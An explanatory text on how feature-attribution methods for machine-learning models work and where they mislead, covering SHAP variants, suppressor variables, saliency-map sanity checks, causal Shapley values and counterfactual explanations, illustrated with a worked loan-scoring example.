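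The two results are close, but they differ more under another rule. Suppose the lender ignored income and used only 5 × savings. The applicant would score 125,000, compared with an average of 160,000. Independent filling gives income zero and savings the whole −35,000. Association-based filling gives income −3,750, the average of its effects in the two possible orders. Learning her income before her savings lowers the expected score by 7,500, because people who earn 75,000 tend to have below-average savings, while learning it after her savings changes nothing. An applicant who received the association-based scores would think her income had counted against her, even though the rule doesn't use it.

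Janzing and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two yes-or-no features always have the same value and the model uses only one of them. Association-based filling divides the credit equally between the two. This is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values give zero to anything that contributes nothing, because the guarantee applies to v, not to the model f. If computing v involves estimating savings from income, then income contributes to v even if f ignores it.

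Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with association-based filling and used independent filling as an approximation that was easier to compute. Other researchers then worked on better estimates of the original definition. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake and that the approximation had been the right quantity all along. The program responds to the numbers in the fields, not to the facts behind them, so to find out what an entry of 75,000 does, we should set that field and leave the others as they would otherwise have been:

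- E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is independent filling, which preserves the missing features' usual associations with one another but removes their associations with the fields we have set.

The main objection is that independent filling produces inputs that no real person would submit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as an "out-of-distribution" problem. If a form has fields for age and years of employment, independent filling will create some 20-year-olds who have worked for thirty years. The lender's formula gives a sensible score for any pair of numbers, but a fitted model was fitted to data that included nobody like this. Its outputs for such people may be close to arbitrary, yet they still count toward the average. The objection doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues' argument, since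 the average does describe what the program would do with those inputs, but the applicant may have little reason to care about them.

Giving credit to a feature that the model never uses can also be useful. An auditor may want to know whether a lender that has dropped income from its rule still disadvantages people on low incomes. The −3,750 shows that it does, but not why. The rival loan model, in which income depends on savings, has the same associations and so gives the same −3,750, even though a pay rise in that model would change neither savings nor the score. To separate the two cases, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the missing features from a causal model of the world.

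### Light blankets and heavy babies

The scores can also go to a feature that the model does use but that has no association with what it predicts. Imagine a nurse who weighs babies in their blankets and records the weight of each blanket separately. If z is the baby's weight and d the blanket's, the model receives

- x₁ = z + d (the reading on the scale)
- x₂ = d (the blanket)

The best prediction of the baby's weight, z, is x₁ − x₂, which is exact. But heavier babies don't tend to have heavier or lighter blankets, so x₂ alone is useless for predicting z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature.

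Suppose babies weigh 4,000 grams on average and blankets 500, and both weights are normally distributed. One baby weighs 4,200 grams and has a 300-gram blanket, so the scale shows 4,500, the average reading. The model subtracts the blanket's weight from the scale reading, so its prediction is 200 grams above average. SHAP with independent filling assigns 0 to the scale reading and +200 to the blanket's weight, as does integrated gradients with average values as its baseline. SHAP with association-based filling assigns +100 to each, because neither number alone would change our estimate and we need both to tell that the baby is heavier than average. LIME gives the scale reading a coefficient of 1 and the blanket's weight a coefficient of −1.

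The statement "the prediction is high because the blanket field is low" correctly describes the program, since editing only that field changes the output. But it does not imply that light blankets go with heavy babies. If the nurse uses a lighter blanket, the scale reading and the blanket field drop by the same amount, and the prediction does not change.

Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then worked out what a range of methods do in a slightly more general case. A model has to tell two classes apart, only x₁ differs between the classes, and the noise in x₁ and x₂ has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best classifier weights the features in the ratio

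- w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

so it uses x₂ whenever the noise is correlated. LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP then generally give x₂ a score other than zero. Keeping only the features with the largest scores doesn't help. In one of the paper's settings (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the weight of the useless-looking feature is slightly larger in size than that of the informative one, and Wilming and colleagues can construct cases where it is more than twice as large.

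Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the nursery, the blanket's covariance is zero because the output equals the baby's weight. Wilming and colleagues favour such methods because they tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. But a nurse who deleted the blanket field because it scored zero would get worse predictions. The covariance and the Shapley value with independent filling can't replace each other, because the first measures what can be learned from a feature by itself and the second measures how the number in the field affects the output.

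Attribution scores do harm when a feature's importance to the model is read as evidence that the feature is related to what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that an expert checking a model may unexpectedly find suppressors among its important features. It also warns that changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the predicted condition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which SHAP, LIME and several other methods failed to dismiss suppressors, but concedes that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

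### What a score implies about a change

The applicant's income has a Shapley value of −5,000 because she earns less than average and the rule rewards income. The negative value doesn't mean that she should earn less. Someone who earned exactly the average, 80,000, would get zero for income, although another dollar would add as much to that person's score as to anyone else's. Such zeros are easy to misread. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

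For a linear rule, we can recover the effect of a one-unit change in a feature by dividing its attribution score by the feature's distance from the average. This gives −5,000 / −5,000 = 1 for income and −35,000 / −7,000 = 5 for savings. For a nonlinear function, the same division gives only the average slope between the baseline and the case. Suppose two models use savings alone. The first adds 5 points per dollar, while the second adds 7.5 points per dollar up to 20,000 and subtracts 5 for each dollar after that. At savings of 25,000, both models output 125,000, so savings get an attribution of +125,000 in both relative to a baseline of zero. But another dollar of savings would raise the first model's output by 5 and lower the second's by 5.

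*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) turns this kind of example into a general result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

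Suppose a person uses the scores to choose between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near one case, for example that more savings would raise the output or that more savings would lower it. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it in favour of the second. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that, for any way of using the scores,

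- specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with a value of one half for each. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen score. This is possible because a complete score also depends on the model's outputs at the baseline, which can lie far from the case. Changing the model there changes the score without affecting its behaviour near the case.

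The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the case and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks are flexible enough, but the lender's linear rule is not. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a method could fail on some awkward function and still work well on the functions that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 per cent of these curves.

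Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, picked 20 cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. They recorded from the outputs whether raising the feature helped and whether the model was unusually sensitive to it, then tried to predict both from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

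This failure arose partly because the experiment treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading goes wrong even on the lender's rule, where everyone with a below-average income gets a negative score for income. Using each feature's lowest value as the baseline avoids the problem, because no case then falls below the baseline. Integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline than with average values, though often still not much better than guessing. A cleverer reading might improve the results on particular datasets, but the theorem covers all readings, so none can be guaranteed to work for every flexible model.

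The theorem concerns what we can infer from complete and linear scores. It doesn't show that attribution methods are bound to disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that they are. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain slope reliably detects whether a model responds to small enough changes.

They advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model. A single run shows the effect of changing one entry, but broader questions take more runs. Suppose ten pixels of an X-ray may contain a hospital's watermark, and we want to know whether changing them by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect with a probability of over 90 per cent and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may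 act together.

### Changing the model

If a heat map describes a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

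Maps of plain slopes passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so a person could have taken the map for a sensible explanation, even though the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar.

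Two replies from 2021 limit what one can conclude from a failed test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. It combines two objects in one picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. The maps highlight the object that determines the label and look different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test and does as well on it as plain slopes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every method it tried that leaves the slopes unmodified, randomising the weights changes the maps, and that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised.

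The original tests can still catch a method whose output has little to do with the model. Passing them is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the network used.

Retraining a model can also change which features rank highest. Suppose a loan form asks for savings at the beginning and at the end of the month, and the two figures are almost always the same. One training run may put most of the weight on the first figure and another run on the second, with equally accurate predictions. A faithful ranking has to change between runs, because a fixed one would be wrong about one of the models. Calling the two features tied would leave them unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features closely track one another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair unranked). The central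 proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version that the proof-checking program Lean has verified.

That verification shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but stability matters more for some uses than for others. A lender uses one model, and a ranking that is faithful to that model can help explain why it refused a loan, even if another training run would have produced a different ranking. But a researcher can't use the ranking to learn whether savings at the beginning or the end of the month matter more for repayment, because the order of those two features is an accident of training.

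### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, hold that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the processes on which the prediction is based. A heat map alone can't establish this, because several accounts of what the model is doing may fit the same map. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, therefore propose treating the output of an attribution method as a source of hypotheses. A hypothesis counts as a scientific explanation only if it makes predictions that could turn out false and that rival hypotheses don't make.

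They model this on the history of scurvy. Lemons cured sailors, which fitted the idea that any citrus juice would work. But boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes often failed, which counted against that idea and suggested that the cure was a particular substance that fresh lemons contain in sufficient quantity. Chemists later identified it as vitamin C.

To say how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E, Boge and Mosig use the measure

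- [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

which runs from −1 to 1. A good test is one where H comes close to 1 for the evidence that turns up, while its rival would have explained the absence of that evidence.

Schuhmacher and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022. They trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and a heat map showed which regions it relied on. The obvious hypothesis was that these regions were tumours, but the network might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. They then stained the tissue chemically to locate the tumours independently, and the result was consistent with the hypothesis.

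Suppose, using invented figures, that the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, and that the stain had a 90 per cent chance of matching the map if the regions were tumours and a 10 per cent chance if they were merely bright. A match then raises the probability of the tumour hypothesis to 90 per cent, and a mismatch would have lowered it to 10 per cent. The explanatory power of the tumour hypothesis is the difference between these two probabilities divided by their sum, (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If tumours were always bright in these images, the stain would match under either hypothesis, so the explanatory power would be zero and the experiment could not distinguish the two hypotheses.

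Boge and Mosig acknowledge that this test examined the network's reasons and revealed nothing new about cancer. They judge a later study more strictly. In that study, Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise a type of tumour with defective DNA repair, and one of its heat maps highlighted regions containing mucus, which doctors already knew to be linked to such tumours. The researchers had used that same knowledge to interpret the map, so the agreement, though reassuring, couldn't also test the interpretation.

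Feldmann and Bajorath tested whether drug molecules that act on two targets in the body share some general structural feature. They trained classifiers to distinguish these molecules from those that act on only one target, then tried the classifiers on a different pair of targets, where they typically did no better than random guessing. This failure suggests that any structural features behind the original predictions were specific to particular pairs of targets, which attribution scores for a single pair could not have revealed.

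## Attribution with a causal model of the world

The refused applicant's low income reduces her score in two ways. The lender's rule counts income itself, and a lower income leaves her with less to save. Shapley values with independent filling include only the first effect. Several methods add the second with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

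### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps Shapley's formula but changes what goes into the empty fields. It uses the values that the missing features would take after an intervention on the known ones:

- v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]

In a causal model of the world, do() sets a person's actual income, whereas Janzing and colleagues used it to set only the number on the form. Setting income to 75,000 lowers expected savings to 30,500 and the expected score to 227,500. Setting savings to 25,000 leaves average income at 80,000, so the expected score is 205,000. The effect of each feature on the expected score again depends on the order in which the features are set.

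| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| If we set it first | −12,500 | −35,000 |
| If we set it second | −5,000 | −27,500 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | −8,750 | −31,250 |

We can split each of these changes into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected score while the features we haven't yet set keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change once those features respond. Income has a direct effect of −5,000 in either order. If we set income first, its indirect effect is −7,500, because expected savings fall by 1,500 and each dollar of savings is worth five points. If we set savings first, they stay fixed when we set income, so the indirect effect is zero. Averaged over the two orders, income's direct effect is −5,000 and its indirect effect is −3,750, for a total of −8,750. Savings have no indirect effect, because income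 doesn't depend on them.

*Causal Shapley Values* also applies the method to a model that predicts bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. The model predicted 6,117 hires for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and both days were about 13 degrees. Independent filling explains both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. A temperature of 13 degrees is cool for October but mild for December. Causal Shapley values give some of the credit to the season, so the explanations differ. This may be closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what is normal, but the paper did not test this on users.

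### Counting causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over orders in which we learn known causes before their effects, and fills the empty fields by association. With income first, the applicant's income gets −12,500 and her savings −27,500.

In this example, the income figure means that if she had earned the average of 80,000, she would have saved 1,500 more and her score would have been 12,500 higher. The causal Shapley value of −8,750 doesn't correspond to any single change, because it averages a case in which savings respond to income with one in which they can't.

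Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, and placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but under this order it received the largest score. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and ordinary Shapley values give these features much of the credit.

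Scoring effects before their causes can also be useful. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, only because women tended to apply to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the rates were 64 and 36 per cent. The researchers trained a network on each dataset and scored gender after department. Gender's score vanished in the first case but not in the second. The admission rates alone would hardly have distinguished the two universities. However, the test assumes that choice of department is a fair reason for the difference, and the data can't establish whether it is.

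Fixing the order makes the scores sensitive to arrows that have no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, one half above average, each coin has a Shapley value of one quarter. Now suppose we draw an arrow from the first coin to the second but give it a strength of zero. The coins behave exactly as before, but if we count causes first, the first coin gets zero and the second gets one half. Causal Shapley values stay at one quarter each.

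### The same records with a different arrow

Suppose again that the lender used only 5 × savings as its score. The applicant scored 125,000, which is 35,000 below average. How much of this shortfall is attributed to income depends on why income and savings vary together.

| Causal relation | Causal Shapley value of income | Causes first, filling by association |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −3,750 | −7,500 |
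| Savings affect income | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0 | −3,750 |
| Each affects the other | −3,750 | −3,750 |

All four relations can produce the same records. Causes-first scoring gets the third row wrong. Neither feature causes the other there, so the method treats them equally and then fills in missing values by association. It therefore credits income for its association with savings, even though a pay rise would not change savings.

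The arrow also changes the attribution under the lender's original rule. If savings affect income, as in the rival loan model, income's causal Shapley value is −800 instead of −8,750.

Diagnosis creates a further difficulty because the thing we want to predict is often a cause of the features. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, which raises the reading by 40, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Their equations imply that a patient with a reading of 130 has a 99 per cent probability of diabetes after eating 25 grams, but only 21 per cent after eating 60. Breakfast is therefore a suppressor, like the baby's blanket, and a large one tends to get a negative Shapley value, as if it protected people from diabetes.

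Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values still give breakfast this negative score, because the model does respond to the breakfast field. Do-Shapley explains the disease instead of the model's output and intervenes on every feature. It gives zero even to glucose, since changing someone's blood sugar doesn't change whether they already have diabetes. Martin and Haufe therefore intervene on the other features but only observe the one they are scoring. Breakfast then gets zero, and glucose keeps its positive score. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and their method corrected the sign. Their scores indicate what a feature reveals about the disease. Explaining why the program's output fell when a nurse entered a larger breakfast still requires a score for that output.

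### Thousands of genes

Calculating Shapley values takes too long when there are thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients, which is much faster. The method fits a simple model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. As the features move from the baseline to the case, each feature's direct causes get credit for the part of its movement that this model predicts.

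The applicant's savings are 7,000 lower than the average person's. Her lower income accounts for 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 of this, which leaves 5,500. The attribution to income is therefore −5,000 − 5 × 1,500 = −12,500, and the attribution to savings is −5 × 5,500 = −27,500. We get the same figures when we count causes first.

Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known effects. For features that had no causes among the others, it ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values ranked them nearly as well but took far longer to compute. Both methods used the true causal equations in this test, which nobody would have in practice.

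The next test used simulated cells, with a network that predicted how far each cell had developed. The method was better than its competitors at identifying which transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, drove the simulation. The last test used real blood cells, some treated with interferon-β, an immune signal. A network predicted which cells had been treated, and the causal graph came from a curated database. The method scored two to three times as high as ordinary integrated gradients and a fast version of SHAP at ranking responsive transcription factors above other genes. The ordinary methods were better at finding genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells.

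Part of this success follows from the graph, because transcription factors tend to be upstream in it and the method moves credit upstream. Michiels and colleagues reply that the scores also track the particular change each cell is going through, which a fixed graph couldn't produce by itself. Their reply is reasonable for the simulated cells. For the real cells, the network used for comparison also drew on curated knowledge about transcription factors, so agreement with it is weaker evidence.

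The scores are also easy to misread. Interferon changes the activity of genes, but changing a gene doesn't alter whether a cell has received interferon, so a high score means only that changing the gene would change the network's output.

### Where the graph comes from

An experiment is the most reliable way to establish an arrow, but a lender can't assign incomes at random. Experts can often supply part of a graph. Users of the software described in *shapr* (2025) arrange features in groups, with causes before effects, and state whether a hidden common cause links the features within each group. Ordering the features was fairly easy for the bicycle data, because seasons affect the weather and not the reverse. Income and savings are harder to order, since each might affect the other.

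Algorithms for causal discovery infer the arrows from data by making assumptions. LiNGAM, one of the best known, assumes that all effects are linear, that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that the background factors are not normally distributed. To see why the last assumption helps, suppose that U in the savings equation is either 0 or 16,000 with equal probability. It has the same mean and standard deviation as before, but a plot of savings against income now shows two parallel lines. The original model explains the lines, because half the people at every income have an extra 16,000. The rival model would need a background factor V whose distribution changed with savings, so V would not be independent of savings. LiNGAM selects the direction that keeps the background factors independent. When everything is normally distributed, as in the original example, both directions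 keep them independent, and the algorithm can't choose between the two.

Hidden common causes can reverse a conclusion. In the drug example, an analyst who had no record of the symptom and drew a single arrow from the drug to survival would recommend treating everyone. Fewer people would then survive than if nobody took the drug.

Smaller errors may matter less. Michiels and colleagues got worse results when they removed or reversed arrows, but adding false ones made almost no difference. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and advise users to have an expert check that information. Even a correct and complete graph may not be enough. *Causal Shapley Values* notes that some effects can't be calculated from observational data when there are hidden causes.

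### Learning effects from simulations

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to manage without a graph. They generate artificial datasets from random structural causal models, so they can calculate the true effects. They then train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict these effects from the data alone. For each feature X, it estimates

- [E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = −1))] / (standard deviation of Y)

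where X is in standard deviations from its mean. This compares only two values. *Null importance* defines causal relevance by the largest difference that any two values of X make to the distribution of Y. A feature that does the same harm when it is too high or too low would count as relevant on that definition but could get zero from FADO.

In the tests, each kind of simulation produced 500 new causal systems. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for systems with five features.

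| Simulated data | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, background factors not normal | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Linear, background factors normal | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hidden common causes | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM was almost perfect when its assumptions held and much worse when the background factors were normally distributed. SHAP was not designed to estimate the effects of interventions, so its low figures don't mean it described the models badly.

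FADO can't remove the basic ambiguity either. Suppose its training data came only from the two loan models, in equal numbers, and we asked for the effect of savings on income. The true answer is 0 in the original model and 1.2 in the rival. Both models produce the same records, so the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0.6, which is wrong for both.

These new systems also came from the same families of simulations as the training data, and FADO did less well on other data. When Flaxman and colleagues combined real features with simulated outcomes, they added columns that were correlated with a true cause but had no effect. FADO gave these columns average effects of between 0.18 and 0.53, while ordinary regression stayed below 0.02. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that FADO reliably gives such columns an effect of zero.

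Another test used a marketing experiment that sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited a website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. Changing this column couldn't make anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03 and the e-mail's at −0.01. SHAP also ranked the copied column first.

FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the results of 124 real randomised trials. But in a randomised trial, the association between treatment and outcome is already an estimate of the treatment's effect, so the test doesn't show that FADO can distinguish causes from mere associations.

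### Choosing the actions first

A causal graph may contain variables that nobody can change, such as age. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, therefore begin with a list of possible actions, each with a starting level and a target level. Their Causal Attribution Score uses Shapley's formula to divide the effect of taking all the actions together. It then expresses each action's part φ_j as a share:

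- score of action j = |φ_j| / Σ_k |φ_k|

Suppose the applicant could get a raise to a salary of 79,000 and a gift of 3,000, which she would save. The raise alone would bring her score to 210,000 and the gift alone to 215,000. Together they would bring it to 225,000, exactly enough for a loan. Neither action changes the decision by itself, so a method that considers one action at a time gives both zero. The Causal Attribution Score gives each one half.

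Georgiades and Varnava ran eight simulations, each with 2,200 cases and three actions that affected one another's results. Their estimated shares differed from the true ones by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.173 when they considered one action at a time. The advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact, as the formula implies.

A related score ranks the features that explain why an action works better for some people than for others. In an experiment, Pennsylvania offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that explained differences in the bonus's effect. This doesn't mean that acquiring a dependant would make the bonus work better. The estimates were also unstable. For one typical participant, the main analysis estimated that the bonus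 shortened unemployment by about 7 per cent, while five reruns gave widely varying estimates that averaged about 14 per cent.

Listing the actions makes the causal question clear. To answer it, the method still assumes that the data include every common cause of the actions and the outcome, and that similar people have taken every combination of actions.

### The decision or the world

*Causal Shapley Values* includes the real-world relations between features, which Janzing and colleagues leave out. Without them, a cause with strong indirect effects, such as a genetic marker, may get no credit. Both choices are defensible, but the scores measure different things. If the lender's rule uses savings alone, the −3,750 for income correctly reflects the effect of the applicant's low pay on her savings, but it can still make her think the program used her income.

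Separating direct from indirect effects doesn't solve the problem. Under the savings-only rule, the program's output differs from the average by −35,000, entirely because of the savings field. Yet the direct effect of savings is only −31,250, because part of the savings shortfall has already been credited to income. A lender that wants to explain its program should therefore also calculate the scores with independent filling.

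Michiels and colleagues accept that their method is true to the data rather than to the model, and say that it isn't meant for finding a model's peculiarities. FADO is even less connected to the lender's decision. If we give it records of income, savings and repayment, it estimates what affects repayment, and the estimate is the same whatever rule the lender uses. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) also starts from the outcome, and follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating an explanation as a summary of an event's causal history.

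A programmer looking for a fault needs attribution scores for the program, and so does an applicant who suspects that the lender used a forbidden field. A biologist deciding which gene to alter needs causal claims about cells, and may no longer need the predictive model once its scores have suggested a candidate.

An applicant cannot learn from any of these scores how to get a loan. Even a raise to 80,000 would leave her 12,500 points short of the threshold, and she could not work that out from a score of −8,750 for income.

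## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

A lender could leave out the scores and tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with savings of 30,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a different input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everybody who receives an automated decision, whether favourable or not. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result from the same model.

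A person who wants a better result needs recourse, meaning actions that would turn the unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation may not identify those actions, because changing a value on an application form can have a different effect from making that change in real life.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different output if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They took the idea from the theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman trusts a colleague only because he is a Capricorn. "If he weren't a Capricorn, she wouldn't trust him" correctly explains her belief, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, a counterfactual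 explanation can correctly account for a model's output even if the model is wrong about the world.

To find one, we keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

- min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, y′ is the output we want, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the actual case. In practice, software starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

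For the applicant, y′ is the threshold of 225,000. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend and a λ of one billionth, the search stops about 14,800 points short of the threshold, because closing the gap further would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. With λ a thousand times larger, the search ends within 15 points of the threshold.

The optimisers that train neural networks can also run this search. They may settle on an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. The lender can explain a decision this way without revealing the model's weights or requiring the applicant to understand them.

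### What counts as small

The search depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all the fields after dividing each by the field's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

- d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

In the population invented for the loan example, the MAD is about 13,500 for income and 6,700 for savings. An income of 100,000 is 1.85 MADs away from the applicant's actual form, and savings of 30,000 are 0.74 MADs away. Using other distance measures leads to advice to change both fields.

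| Distance | Change in income | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, measured in dollars | +962 | +4,808 |
| Straight line, measured in standard deviations | +3,448 | +4,310 |
| Sum of changes, measured in MADs | 0 | +5,000 |

All three changes bring the score to 225,000, as do many others. Using the recommended distance tends to produce explanations that change few fields, which makes them easier to state. But we can't determine from any distance calculated from other people's records whether this applicant would find it easier to save or to earn more.

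A badly chosen distance can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction. With unscaled straight-line distance, the search assigned race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data recorded only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even an absurd change in the average counted as small. With the recommended distance, the grade averages did not change.

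For the two black students, the explanations changed race as well as the exam score. One student would have had an average prediction if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been "white". This is direct evidence that the network used race. The explanations for the three white students didn't mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions. A counterfactual explanation lists enough changes to alter the output, but it may omit other fields that matter. When several explanations are about equally close, a lender could choose the one that leaves out an embarrassing field.

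Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different explanations. One of them is then more likely to be useful, since a person may be unable to change the field that the nearest one mentions. However, the lender still has to choose which few of the many possible explanations to send.

Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use almost the same search, and they find barely visible changes that give a picture an entirely different label. Such a change fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation but explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. A lender can limit each field of a loan form to sensible values, or accept only combinations that resemble real applicants, but it is much harder to specify what a realistic image looks like.

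### Editing a field and changing a fact

If we edit one field at a time, the applicant needs an income of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. Karimi and colleagues point out that she could get the loan with a smaller raise, because people with higher incomes also save more. Their calculation follows the three steps for answering a counterfactual question with a structural causal model:

1. Infer the background factor from the facts: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
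2. Set income to 85,000 and leave the savings equation unchanged.
3. Recompute everything that depends on income: savings = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and score = 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of 10,000 is therefore just enough. If she waited until she earned 100,000, she would have savings of 32,500 and a score of 262,500, far more than she needed. The figure of 100,000 is still correct as the entry in the income field that would have changed the decision with savings left at 25,000.

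Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

- choose the feasible action A that minimises cost(A; x)
- subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the lender's decision, and x_A describes the person after the action, as calculated by the three steps. The applicant's extra 3,000 in savings adds nothing to the cost, because it results from the raise.

In Karimi and colleagues' simulation, the raise counted as about half as large a change as saving another 5,000. They divided each change by the feature's range, so the comparison depends on how widely income and savings vary. In the population used here, both changes equal half a standard deviation, so they would count as equal if measured in standard deviations. The causal model shows that either action would work, but only the applicant knows which is easier.

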